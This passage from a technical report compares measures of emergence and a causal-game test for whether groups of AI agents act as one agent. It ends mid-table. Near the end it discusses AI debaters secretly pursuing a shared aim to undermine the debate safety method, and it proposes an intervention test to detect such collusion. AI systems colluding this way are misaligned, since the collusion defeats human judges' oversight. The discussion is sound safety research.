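All these measures depend on what counts as a part. Mediano and colleagues illustrate this with the parity of two bits. We can describe the same pair by its first bit and its parity, since together these determine the second bit. Parity is then one of the parts, so the information about the target is unique to that part and there is no synergy, even though the system hasn't changed. They consider this a strength of the theory, because a theory about wholes and parts should give different answers when the parts change. This is reasonable, but it makes emergence a relation between a system and a way of dividing it, not a property of the system alone.

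Riedl and Rosas make the best case for using the approach anyway. AI researchers say that networks, teams of agents and pairs of people and chatbots are "more than the sum of their parts", usually without defining the phrase well enough for others to compare or dispute the claims. Riedl and Rosas propose that behavior is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Behavior can fail to meet this standard, and the standard applies to any system with parts.

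The best evidence for this view comes from work by Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues on attention heads, the components of a language model that combine information from different words. Synergy between heads was concentrated in the models' middle layers and was absent before training. Disabling synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones did. Because the researchers intervened on the parts, their results largely counter the objection that synergy is only a pattern in the data.

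Riedl and Rosas also discuss a study by Riedl and Ben Weidmann in which people answered questions with and without an AI system. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that on the hardest of these, neither partner alone has much information about the right answer, so what remains must be synergy. They also count it as synergy when the AI merely brings out something the person already knew. By that standard, a person and a notebook that jogs their memory have synergy, though nobody would call them a single agent. So synergy can show that a combination is useful without showing that it has goals of its own.

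Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory leaves researchers to choose the parts, the target, the time step and the rule for redundancy. In a language model, the parts could be neurons, attention heads or whole layers. They recommend justifying each choice on theoretical grounds and checking that the result holds under at least one alternative. They also say that synergy in observed data does not justify a causal conclusion, and that researchers who want to draw one should randomly vary the supposed cause.

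## The view that a group is one agent when treating it as one predicts what it does

Effective information, integrated information and synergy can all be high in a system that has no goals. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) instead call a group a collective agent if a model that treats it as one rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts its behavior, including after someone intervenes. They worry that several simple AI systems might accidentally form such an agent, with goals that none of them has alone, but the definition applies equally to firms and countries.

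The idea goes back to Daniel Dennett, whose test List quotes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Under this test, anything is an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", that is, by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The test needs to be somewhat stricter, because a rock that happens to fit a pipe does exactly what an agent with the goal of blocking the pipe would do.

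### Adapting to a different world

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This definition excludes the rock, which would stay the same shape if the pipe were wider.

Their example of an agent is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If someone reverses the odds on the cheese, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

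Unlike the interventions in the earlier sections, this test requires the experimenter to change how the world works for long enough that the mouse can learn. Putting the mouse on the right-hand square gives it nothing to adapt to. A transition matrix that takes the mouse's habits as given doesn't show whether those habits would change, so effective information (EI) calculated from it cannot distinguish the mouse from a wind-up toy that always turns right.

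The answer also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself but is one when considered together with the process that created it. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies stop changing after training.

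### Games and best responses

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides the mathematics for describing such agents. A causal game is a causal model in which some variables are decisions. Each variable has a mechanism variable, which determines how that variable depends on its inputs. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, such as "always go right", and the mechanism of the cheese's location is the 90% chance that it is on the right. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's means that the mouse would change its rule if someone changed the odds.

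Jørgensen and colleagues use a version of this framework. Let c be a setting of all the other mechanisms, and let U be a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. A decision rule s is a best response if

s ∈ arg max over s′ of E[U | s′, c]

In words, no other rule has a higher expected utility in that context. A decision-maker is an agent with utility U if it chooses a best response in every possible context. When several agents respond to one another, a Nash equilibrium is a set of rules, one per agent, in which each rule is a best response to the others. A game can have more than one equilibrium. If two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers opera and the other football, their game has three equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each independently picks their own favorite with probability 2/3.

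A constant utility function would make this definition empty, because every rule would tie for best and the rock would count as a perfectly rational agent that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a model makes no false predictions only because it makes no predictions at all. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if it responds differently to the same inputs in at least two contexts, which excludes the rock.

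That requirement excludes the rock but still allows a constant utility function. Suppose a mouse goes right when the ice is slippery and left when it isn't, wherever the cheese is. The mouse behaves differently in two contexts, and any rule is a best response under a constant utility function, so the mouse counts as a non-trivial agent with no preferences. A simple fix would be to also require the utility function to rule out some behavior, so that the claim of agency could be wrong.

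### Replacing several agents with one

To decide whether a group is one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues compare two games. One contains the members, and the other has a single decision-maker in their place. The second must be a causal abstraction of the first, which means that it gives the right answer for every permitted intervention. Three choices connect the games:

- An alignment assigns a set of low-level variables to each high-level variable. It can leave some low-level variables out.
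- A value mapping, τ, translates the values of those variables, for example from individual votes to a country's policy.
- An intervention mapping, ω, translates changes in the low-level mechanisms into changes in the high-level ones. A tax on citizens might become a change in what their country prefers.

If V stands for the low-level variables and V* for the high-level ones, the requirement for every intervention y that ω covers is

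P(τ(V)) after y = P(V*) after ω(y)

If there are several equilibria, both games must produce the same set of probability distributions. The abstraction is "strong" if every setting of a high-level mechanism also corresponds to some low-level intervention.

As with EI, the modeler has to choose the interventions, but here the modeler only decides which ones to permit. The one-agent model must correctly predict what the group does under each permitted intervention, so the weights on the interventions make no difference and Aaronson's objection to EI does not apply.

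### An actor and a critic

Many reinforcement-learning systems consist of an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward from each possible action, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is the prediction y for the action it takes, and the critic's is −(r − y)², where r is the actual reward. Neither part maximizes reward. The actor's utility would be higher if the critic overrated every action, and the critic's utility is highest when its prediction is correct, even if the reward is zero.

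In the one-step case, an action leads to state 0 or state 1, and the state determines the chance of a reward. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities of reaching state 1 after actions 0 and 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in the two states. An accurate critic predicts

q₀ = (1 − s₀) r₀ + s₀ r₁

q₁ = (1 − s₁) r₀ + s₁ r₁

The actor takes action 1 if q₁ is at least as high as q₀. The one-agent model replaces the actor and critic with a single agent that chooses the action with the higher expected reward. The expected rewards are the same two expressions, so both models predict the same action whatever values an experimenter gives to s₀, s₁, r₀ and r₁. The table shows some invented values, with s₀ = 0.3, s₁ = 0.9, r₀ = 0.2 and r₁ = 0.8 at the start.

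| What someone changes | q₀ | q₁ | Actor's choice | Reward maximizer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |
| Swaps the rewards of the two states | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps the effects of the two actions | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the critic predict 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

This result solves a puzzle about actor-critic systems. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, found a seemingly reasonable causal diagram of such a system that treats only the critic as an agent. The diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although it plainly tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues showed that a diagram this detailed should contain two agents. They also proposed a coarser diagram with one agent, which gives the expected incentives, but they did not prove it valid.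 Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser diagram is valid.

The proof does not cover the last row of the table, because the one-agent model has no variable for the critic and ω therefore does not include interventions on it. Tampering with the critic as in that row cuts the expected reward from 0.74 to 0.38, so the pair maximizes reward only as long as nobody interferes with one of its parts.

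Jørgensen and colleagues' proof also assumes that the critic is accurate about both actions, although the critic's score depends only on its prediction for the action the actor takes. Without that assumption, suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.38 for action 0 but wrongly predicts 0.10 for action 1. The actor takes action 0, for which the prediction is correct, and neither part can improve its own score by changing alone. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the pair never takes the better action. In a real system, something would have to keep the predictions accurate, such as trying every action from time to time.

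### Sharing a goal is not enough

The actor and the critic can form one agent even though their goals differ. Jørgensen and colleagues also describe two agents that don't form one agent even though they have the same goal. Each chooses 0 or 1. Both receive a utility of 2 if they both choose 1, a utility of 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for each. With two separate agents, both choosing 0 is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. The one-agent model doesn't predict this outcome, so it is not a valid abstraction.

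The answer changes if each agent chooses assuming that the other will then respond as well as it can. Both choose 1, and Jørgensen and colleagues count the pair as a collective agent. If two joint choices were equally good, the agents would also need to break the tie in the same way. Whether a group is one agent therefore depends on how its members reason about one another as well as on what they want. This is an advantage over the procedure of Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that it mistakenly assigns all decisions that serve a shared utility to one agent.

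### Five countries and a thousand voters

Exact abstraction is too much to expect of most real groups, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tested an approximate version in a simulation. Five countries with 99 to 412 citizens each, 1,000 in total, vote on how much to pollute. If a country pollutes by q and the world total is Q, each of its citizens has a utility of

a q − b q² − d Q²

The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The interventions lower a, as a tax or a campaign might. In the detailed game, every citizen is a player. In the coarse game, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form, A q − B q² − D Q², and at equilibrium it pollutes by

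q = A/(2B) − (D/B) Q

The researchers estimated D/B for each country from simulations that changed only the preferences of other countries' citizens. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into values of A/B, and tested it on 500 more. The baseline always predicts the outcome that occurs without any intervention. Errors are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

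| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Model compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting uses payments to make voting honestly each citizen's best strategy, then picks the level that maximizes the sum of their utilities. That sum has the same form as the country's utility, so each country is exactly one agent, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. Median voting doesn't guarantee this, so its low error is more informative.

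The random dictator rule picks one citizen from each country at random and follows that citizen's preferences. Once we know who the dictators are, every country behaves exactly like a rational agent with its dictator's utility. The model does badly because the network learns only how preferences have changed, not who has been picked. Its high error shows that a country's goal is unpredictable from one vote to the next. This is a good reason to deny that the country is one lasting agent, but it doesn't show that the country's choices lack a goal.

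The low errors are also weaker evidence of agency than they seem. Setting each country's A/B to 2(q + (D/B) Q) reproduces any set of pollution levels exactly. The network receives the preferences of all 1,000 citizens and can output any values of A/B, so a perfect fit is possible for any voting rule with a definite outcome, even one that raises pollution whenever citizens want less of it. The simulation therefore mainly tests whether the network can learn the outcomes. A stricter test would let each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens and check whether the model predicts how the country responds to the others.

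The approximate version also depends, once again, on an intervention distribution. Jørgensen and colleagues drew each country's average reduction in *a* uniformly between 0 and 0.1 and spread it randomly over the citizens. With much smaller reductions and the same voting rules, the baseline would have been nearly right, so the model could have improved on it less.

### When a group cannot be an agent

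Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out a collective agent. It applies when the one-agent model is a strong abstraction, every member follows a fixed rule whatever happens to the other mechanisms, and the translation to the high level keeps different inputs to the group's decision distinct.

1. Take any two ways in which the rest of the high-level world might work. Because the abstraction is strong, some low-level intervention brings about each of them.
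2. The members follow the same rules in both cases, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way.
3. The translation keeps those inputs distinct, so the group as a whole also responds to the same inputs in the same way.
4. A non-trivial agent responds differently in at least two contexts, so the group is not one.

The condition about inputs matters because merging different inputs can make a fixed rule look as if it has changed. Suppose a bank's loan officers approve every safe application and reject every risky one. A model that records only that an application has arrived will show the bank approving fewer loans in a recession, as if its policy had changed, when only the mix of applications is different.

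The proof also requires the high-level model to include every input to the members' decisions, a condition missing from the proposition. Suppose a lingering smell marks the side where the cheese usually is, and a mouse on dry ground always follows the smell. In a model that includes the smell, the mouse's rule never changes, so it is not a non-trivial agent. In a model without the smell, the mouse changes sides when someone changes which side usually has the cheese, just as an agent seeking cheese would. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of relativity, since in their method too, whether a variable counts as a decision depends on which other variables are in the model. This relativity also suggests how neurons that follow fixed physical laws can make up a person who adapts. But it means that nobody can use the result to conclude that a group is not an agent without first checking that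 the model includes everything the members respond to.

### Groups with beliefs of their own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have a richer account of group agency. According to List, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A firm or a court can meet these conditions even if its members disagree. Jørgensen and colleagues require only the right behavior, so they don't need to find anything in the group that serves as a belief.

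In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit argue that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot generally be a function of its members' judgments on the same proposition. A standard example is a court of three judges who must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
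| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's three answers are inconsistent. If the court derives its verdict from its answers to the first two questions, it finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. The court has a view of its own in the sense that its verdict still supervenes on all the judges' opinions together, but not on their opinions about liability alone.

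A skeptic about group agents can reply that members act strategically. Judge 2 thinks the defendant should win, and can secure that result by voting insincerely that the contract was invalid. The court then seems to have changed its mind about the contract without any new evidence. We can explain this easily by looking at the judges, but not by treating the court as one agent that forms beliefs from evidence. The objection is strongest against groups whose rules reward such tactics, and much weaker against groups whose rules make honest voting each member's best strategy, as Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting does.

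List takes group agents to be real because we cannot make sense of some organizations without treating them as agents. This is a stricter standard than correct prediction. The one-agent model of the actor and critic is valid, but anyone who knows both parts can predict everything the model predicts, and also what happens when someone tampers with the critic. List says that striking workers are not a group agent, because the agency remains with the individuals. On the predictive view, they could be one for as long as they responded to each pay offer as a single bargainer would. The predictive standard is better for anticipating what a group will do, but it is a poor basis for holding the group responsible, because responsibility takes more than behaving as if the group had a goal.

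*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies List and Pettit's account to AI and suggests that AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations. It argues that if specialization makes AI more efficient, agents will need to cooperate, and that group agency may easily emerge from their cooperation. Both accounts give reason to doubt the step from cooperation to group agency. The strikers cooperate without becoming a group agent in List's sense, and two agents with identical goals can settle on 0 and 0 when a single agent would have chosen 1 and 1.

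## What the measures say about a group of AI agents

A group of three AI agents that each vote yes or no in every round has only eight possible voting patterns, so it is small enough to test with every measure. The three committees below are groups of this kind that differ only in how one round's votes lead to the next. The committees are invented, and their figures were calculated for this report.

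- In the unanimity committee, all three agents vote yes again if all three have just voted yes. Otherwise they all vote no.
- In the majority committee, each agent copies the last majority with probability 0.9 and otherwise votes the other way.
- In the independent committee, each agent ignores the others and repeats its own last vote with probability 0.9.

### Three committees

The unanimity committee has the same structure as the convergent eight-state system. Seven of the eight voting patterns lead to three noes and the other leads to three yeses, so effective information (EI) is 0.54 bits. If we record only whether all three agents said yes, each of the two macrostates leads to itself and EI is 1 bit.

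In the majority committee, suppose yes has just won. Each agent then votes yes with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty per agent and 3 × 0.469 = 1.407 bits for all three. The uncertainty is the same when no has won. Over the whole experiment, three yeses follow with probability ½ × (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.365, and so do three noes. Each of the six split patterns follows with probability ½ × (0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.045. Therefore

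H(average row) = 2 × 0.365 × log₂(1/0.365) + 6 × 0.045 × log₂(1/0.045) = 2.269 bits

EI = 2.269 − 1.407 = 0.862 bits

If we record only which side won, the same side wins again whenever at least two of the three agents copy it. This happens with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, which leaves 0.184 bits of uncertainty about the next winner. EI is then 1 − 0.184 = 0.816 bits.

In the independent committee, each agent's vote gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about its next vote, so EI is 3 × 0.531 = 1.593 bits. If we again record only the winner, the same side wins the next vote with probability 0.972 after a unanimous vote and 0.828 after a two-to-one vote. Three of the four voting patterns that produce each winner are two to one, so the average probability that the same side wins again is 0.864, and EI is 0.426 bits.

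| Committee | EI of the votes (bits) | EI of the group (bits) | Effectiveness of the votes | Effectiveness of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.54 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Independent | 1.59 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

For the majority committee, Hoel's original theory assigns more causal power to the individual votes than to the majority, but the revised theory, which uses effectiveness (CP), assigns much more to the majority. The results differ only because the original theory multiplies effectiveness by a size term, which is 3 for eight patterns of votes and 1 for two macrostates.

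Grouping the majority committee's votes by outcome loses 0.05 bits of EI because it discards the margin, which carries information about the previous round. The probability that yes won that round is 99.9% after three yeses, but only 90% after two yeses and a no. No other grouping would produce a gain, because the EI of the individual votes already equals their channel capacity.

Only the unanimity committee shows a gain in EI. Aaronson's objection applies fully to that gain, because an experimenter who starts half of the trials with three yeses gets 1 bit from the individual votes too. The majority committee's two groups are the same size, so the proof about equal-sized groups rules out a gain there.

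Neither version of the theory measures whether a committee wants anything. The figures would be the same whether "yes" meant approving a loan, opening a window or nothing at all. The unanimity committee has the highest score, even though after one round it repeats the same vote forever and no longer responds to anything.

### The same committees under other measures

The groupings for unanimity and majority are dynamically consistent, because every pattern in a group has the same chance of leading to any given group. The grouping for the independent committee is not dynamically consistent, because a unanimous majority is more likely to last than a narrow one. Hoel's revised theory would therefore reject that grouping.

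Synergy gives a different ranking. The table uses Yang, Wang and Zhang's decomposition of EI, which subtracts the information each agent's vote gives about the next round from the information all three votes give together.

| Committee | EI of all three votes (bits) | Sum of each vote's EI (bits) | Synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.544 | 0.414 | 0.130 |
| Majority | 0.862 | 0.507 | 0.355 |
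| Independent | 1.593 | 1.593 | 0 |

The majority committee now ranks first. At least two votes are needed to know its outcome, whereas under unanimity one is often enough, because a single no settles the next round.

Under the revised formula for integrated information, all three committees score 0 as wholes, for different reasons. The independent agents have no links to cut. The unanimity committee has only one possible next state, which the formula counts as no integration. In the majority committee, at least two agents are always on the same side, so the third agent's vote doesn't affect who wins, and cutting that agent's links to the other two changes nothing. The majority committee's score is hard to accept as a judgment about groups, since it would apply to any majority vote among three voters.

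On the predictive view of Jørgensen and colleagues, none of the committees is a non-trivial agent. Every member follows a fixed rule and responds only to the votes, so the group's behavior does not adapt. To get a different answer, we would need to know what the members would do if the consequences of a yes vote changed.

### What a real calculation needs

Agents that read and write text have far more than two states. A message of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible forms, and an agent's next action may depend on many such messages.

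Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, show how far one has to simplify to write the states down. Their agents meet in pairs, choose one of two words, and remember their own and their partner's choices from the last five meetings. Each meeting has four possible outcomes, so an agent has

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

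possible memories. The researchers took from each language model the probability that it would choose the first word given each memory. This list of 1,365 numbers fully describes an agent in the game. They built it to simulate large groups, but it is also what someone would need to calculate EI.

Two such agents have about 1.9 million joint states, which a computer can handle, but twenty-four have about 10⁷⁵. Because the agents are interchangeable, we can predict the group correctly by recording only how many agents have each memory, but that still leaves about 10⁵¹ states.

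The next requirement is an intervention distribution. If an agent's text were set uniformly at random, it would almost always be nonsense. Equal weights are a strange choice even for the 1,365 memories. Once a group has agreed on a word, nearly every agent remembers only that word, but just two of the 1,365 memories contain five meetings of complete agreement on one word. Equal weights would therefore give the group's normal condition almost no influence on the result. Weighting the memories by their observed frequencies would leave almost no variation to measure in a group that always agrees.

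Someone also has to decide what counts as part of the group. Suppose the majority committee keeps its tally in a shared file. The votes determine what the file contains next, and each agent copies the file with probability 0.9. If we leave the file out of the group and hold it fixed, the agents' votes have no effect on their next votes, so EI over one step is 0. If we include the file, EI is 1.86 bits, with 1 bit from the votes' effect on the file and 0.86 bits from the file's effect on the votes. The same choice arises for search tools, long-term memory and users who read one answer before writing the next prompt.

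Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are another difficult case. Copies of a model share the same weights, but if nothing the agents do can change them, they are a fixed background and not part of the system's state. If the agents' output becomes training data for the next version, the weights belong inside the system's boundary, at least over a period long enough to include that training.

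Finally, finding the best grouping requires a search. The possible combinations of three agents' votes can be grouped in 4,140 ways, those of four agents in about 10 billion, and those of five in about 10²⁶. Searching only for ways to divide the agents into teams is much easier, since ten agents can be divided in 115,975 ways. But then someone has to decide in advance what counts as a team's state, and the committees show how much that choice matters.

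### Shortening the search

*Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) offers a way to avoid trying every grouping. SVD, or singular value decomposition, breaks a transition matrix into independent patterns and gives each a strength, called its singular value. If every state leads to a different next state, we could run the process backwards, and all the singular values are 1. If several states have the same effects, some of the singular values fall to 0. The paper calls these duplicates redundant pathways and treats them as the source of causal emergence.

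The method works well on the committees. The last two columns of the table compare the average singular value before and after dropping the zeros.

| Committee | Singular values | Average of all eight | Average without zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 2.65, 1, and six zeros | 0.46 | 1.82 |
| Majority | 1.49, 1.48, and six zeros | 0.37 | 1.49 |
| Independent | 1, three of 0.8, three of 0.64, and 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

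Two patterns are enough for the unanimity and majority committees, which suggests two macrostates, while the independent committee has no redundant patterns. The method finds this without testing any of the 4,140 groupings. Its result for the majority committee matches that of the revised theory, although EI falls there. This is consistent with Liu and Zhang's warning that the two measures are used to answer different questions, even though the construction approximately maximizes EI.

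The shortcut makes the search easier, but it still requires the full transition matrix, which means listing every state. When the probabilities are estimated, hardly any singular value will be exactly 0, so someone has to decide which ones are small enough to drop. The remaining patterns may also mix many states, in which case they only approximate a grouping.

A neural network can remove the need to write out the matrix. The network built by Yang and colleagues learns from recorded data how to compress a system's state into a few macro variables, how those variables change, and how to reconstruct the detailed state from them. From brain scans of 830 people watching the same film, it learned a single macro variable.

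To maximize EI, the network has to approximate uniform interventions using data that weren't collected uniformly, so it gives rare macrostates more weight. Suppose a group of agents agreed in 190 of 200 recorded rounds and disagreed in ten. To give agreement and disagreement equal influence, the method would count each disagreement 19 times as heavily as each agreement, so ten rounds would supply half of the evidence. Reweighting also cannot show what happens in situations that never occurred.

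Yang and colleagues also assume that the data include every relevant variable, which is often false for AI agents. A private instruction given to several agents could make them act together, and a network trained on data that omit it might model the coordination as the agents' influence on one another. The researcher also sets the permitted prediction error and the number of macro variables, then compares the results across different numbers of variables. These methods can suggest a good macro description of a group, but they can't establish the group's boundary or the effects of untried interventions.

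### Identical copies with one goal

Copies of one model can look like one agent or several, depending on the intervention, even when they have the same instructions and goal. Suppose three such copies receive the same input and run without randomness, so that they always act alike. Retraining the model changes all three together, so they look like one agent. But changing one copy's instructions changes only that copy, so under this intervention they look like three.

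On Hoel's measures, three isolated copies that each reliably keep a yes-or-no vote have an EI of 3 bits, because an experimenter can set each vote separately. Their effectiveness is already 1, the maximum, so describing them as a group cannot raise either measure. Integrated information theory also treats the copies as separate. Their shared weights do not connect them, because no copy can use the weights to affect another.

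Information decomposition counts the copies' agreement as redundancy. If they always vote alike and never change their vote, the shared vote gives 1 bit about its own future, and so does each copy. Ψ is the information from the whole minus the sum of the information from each part, so it is 1 − 3 = −2 bits for three copies and −99 bits for a hundred. Riedl and Rosas state more generally that cloned or perfectly synchronized parts provide only redundant information because they cannot complement one another. This redundancy is useful because the group can lose a copy without losing any information.

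They explain the apparent conflict by distinguishing two meanings of integration. Redundancy measures "integration-as-oneness", and synergy measures cooperation between parts that complement each other. This means that a negative Ψ is not evidence against a group being a single agent. But redundancy is poor evidence for it, since a thousand thermostats of the same model in rooms at the same temperature are highly redundant too.

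The answer is less obvious under the predictive view. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example of two agents with a shared utility that could both settle on 0, although both would do better with 1. If the agents are identical copies without randomness, they cannot choose differently. If each copy takes this into account, it only has to compare both choosing 0 with both choosing 1, so it chooses 1, and the pair does what a single agent would do. Jørgensen and colleagues note that agents interacting with copies of themselves may require a different notion of rationality, but leave the details for later work.

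The result reverses if the pair succeeds only when their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would pick 0 for one and 1 for the other. Two identical copies with the same input always fail if they choose deterministically, and succeed at most half the time if they choose at random. Riedl's guessing game posed a similar problem, since ten agents that all guess alike can miss the target forever. The copies need something that distinguishes them, such as a different number in each one's instructions, before they can divide the work as a single agent would.

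A shared goal and shared weights therefore don't make copies one agent. The copies can act as one when they should all do the same thing, but they need a way to coordinate when the task requires different actions. On List's richer account, even successful coordination might not be enough, because each copy could have the goal while the group has no beliefs or aims of its own.

### When the size of a group changes its behavior

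An experiment by Flint and colleagues, published in PNAS in August 2026, shows that a group of copies of a model can end up with a preference its members did not start with. When two agents meet, both gain 100 points if they choose the same word and lose 50 if they don't. They get no points for agreement across the whole group. The researchers tested 11 pairs of words with groups of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B, all models from early 2025 or before. They simulated the large groups after checking the simulations against real agents.

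In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes led agents that began neutral to settle reliably on one word, and sometimes led the group to settle on the word its members had initially disfavored. Llama agents, for example, individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay". A standard model in which agents have fixed biases predicts only the strengthening. The other two results depend on how the language models respond to what they remember.

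Increasing the group size generally made the outcome more certain. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but they settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and 100% with a thousand. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Large groups of Llama agents were an exception, often failing to agree on a word for two of the pairs.

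The researchers explain the effect with an equation for very large groups. If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting one with memory j, then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

where the sum covers all pairs of memories. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide the outcome. In a large group, chance averages out and the equation determines where the group ends up.

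This is strong evidence that tests of a single agent can miss what many agents will do, at least in simple games, but weak evidence that the group is an agent. For some pairs of words, a group can stably agree on either word, so a large group that starts close enough to agreement on the less favored word stays with it. That resembles William James's iron filings more than his Romeo. To show that the group was pursuing a word, someone would have to put an obstacle in its way and see whether it found another route.

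EI can also be low when the outcome is nearly certain. If agreement is stable on only one word, a large group will come to agree on that word from almost any starting point, so its starting state gives almost no information about its final state. Over that period, determinism and degeneracy are both close to 1, and EI is close to 0.

### Groups with the same budget as one agent

A group that outperforms one agent may simply have used more computation. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a dispute about this. Tran and Kiela argue that one agent makes better use of a fixed budget than several agents that pass summaries to one another, because a summary can lose information but never add any. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem behind Aaronson's objection. They confirmed their prediction on multi-step reasoning questions. Other researchers have proved that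 a group's advantage grows with the length and breadth of a task. One group of agents completed a million-step task without an error by dividing it into single steps.

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, tested groups of identical agents in November against three baselines with the same token budget: one agent, a majority vote among independent agents, and pass@n. Pass@n is the probability that at least one of n independent attempts is correct. If an agent solves a question with probability p, then

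pass@n = 1 − average of (1 − p)ⁿ

over all the questions. If p is always 0.1, for example, six attempts include a correct answer 47% of the time. No method of choosing among independent answers can do better than pass@n, however clever it is. A group that beats it must have produced correct answers through interaction.

When every agent had all the information, three existing group methods, including debate, failed to beat a majority vote on any of six benchmarks. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more copies soon stops helping. Discussion can also persuade the one agent with the right answer to abandon it.

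The results changed when each of four agents held only some of the important facts. The table gives the accuracy of groups of Qwen3.8-27B agents on these problems and pass@n at each group's budget.

| What the agents exchanged | Group accuracy | Pass@n |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 37% | 70% |
| Answers and reasons, for two rounds | 69% | 70% |
| Only their private facts | 96% | 65% |

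Forwarding facts clearly beat every way of choosing among the agents' separate answers. But a single agent with all the facts and an equal budget was right 94% of the time. The facts are synergistic, meaning they reveal the answer only when combined, and one agent can combine them about as well as four. The gain is therefore good evidence that the agents' communication worked, but much weaker evidence of a group-level mind.

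In another version, each agent could read only one message but could give its reading allowance to another agent. In about a third of the Qwen3.8-27B groups, one agent collected enough allowances to read everything. Allowing transfers raised accuracy from 50% to 68%, although five other models rarely or never organized themselves this way. The successful groups did better by, in effect, relying on one member to solve the problem.

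After training, the ability belonged to the group in a stronger sense. He and colleagues trained successive generations of smaller agents on their group's discussions. Over five generations, group accuracy rose from 51% to 89%, while agents working alone with a quarter of the private facts stayed below 18%. The agents had learned to share what they knew. This is a collective skill, but a good team of separate agents would have it too.

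*PACE* (November 2026) found little advantage for groups on practical computer tasks. With the same number of iterations, groups averaged 4 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 7 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Each of the 18 comparisons used only 20 tasks, so small differences mean little. In another comparison with roughly equal computation, two group methods beat repeated sampling from one model by 1.3 and 2.7 points.

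Performance is a poor test of whether a group is an agent. A market can set better prices than any trader without wanting anything, and a badly run firm can have goals and fail to achieve them. These experiments measure whether a group gets more answers right, but they don't change the effects of the group's actions and check whether its members adjust their joint behavior to reach the same goal.

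The distinction matters for AI debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that debaters who secretly pursued a shared aim would undermine the method, even if each round looked like a good argument. An investigator could change what the judge rewards and test whether a one-agent model predicts both debaters' responses better than a two-agent model. This test needs care, as the simulation of countries as single agents shows, because a sufficiently flexible one-agent model can fit almost any behavior. Language-model agents also may not choose best responses, and agents that are still learning may cycle without reaching an equilibrium.

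### The positions compared

For each position, the table shows what it measures, what someone has to decide before using it, and its results for the committees. Only integrated information theory is meant to find a group's boundary, and only the predictive view tests for goals.

| Position | What it measures | What someone must choose first | Result for the committees | What it addresses |
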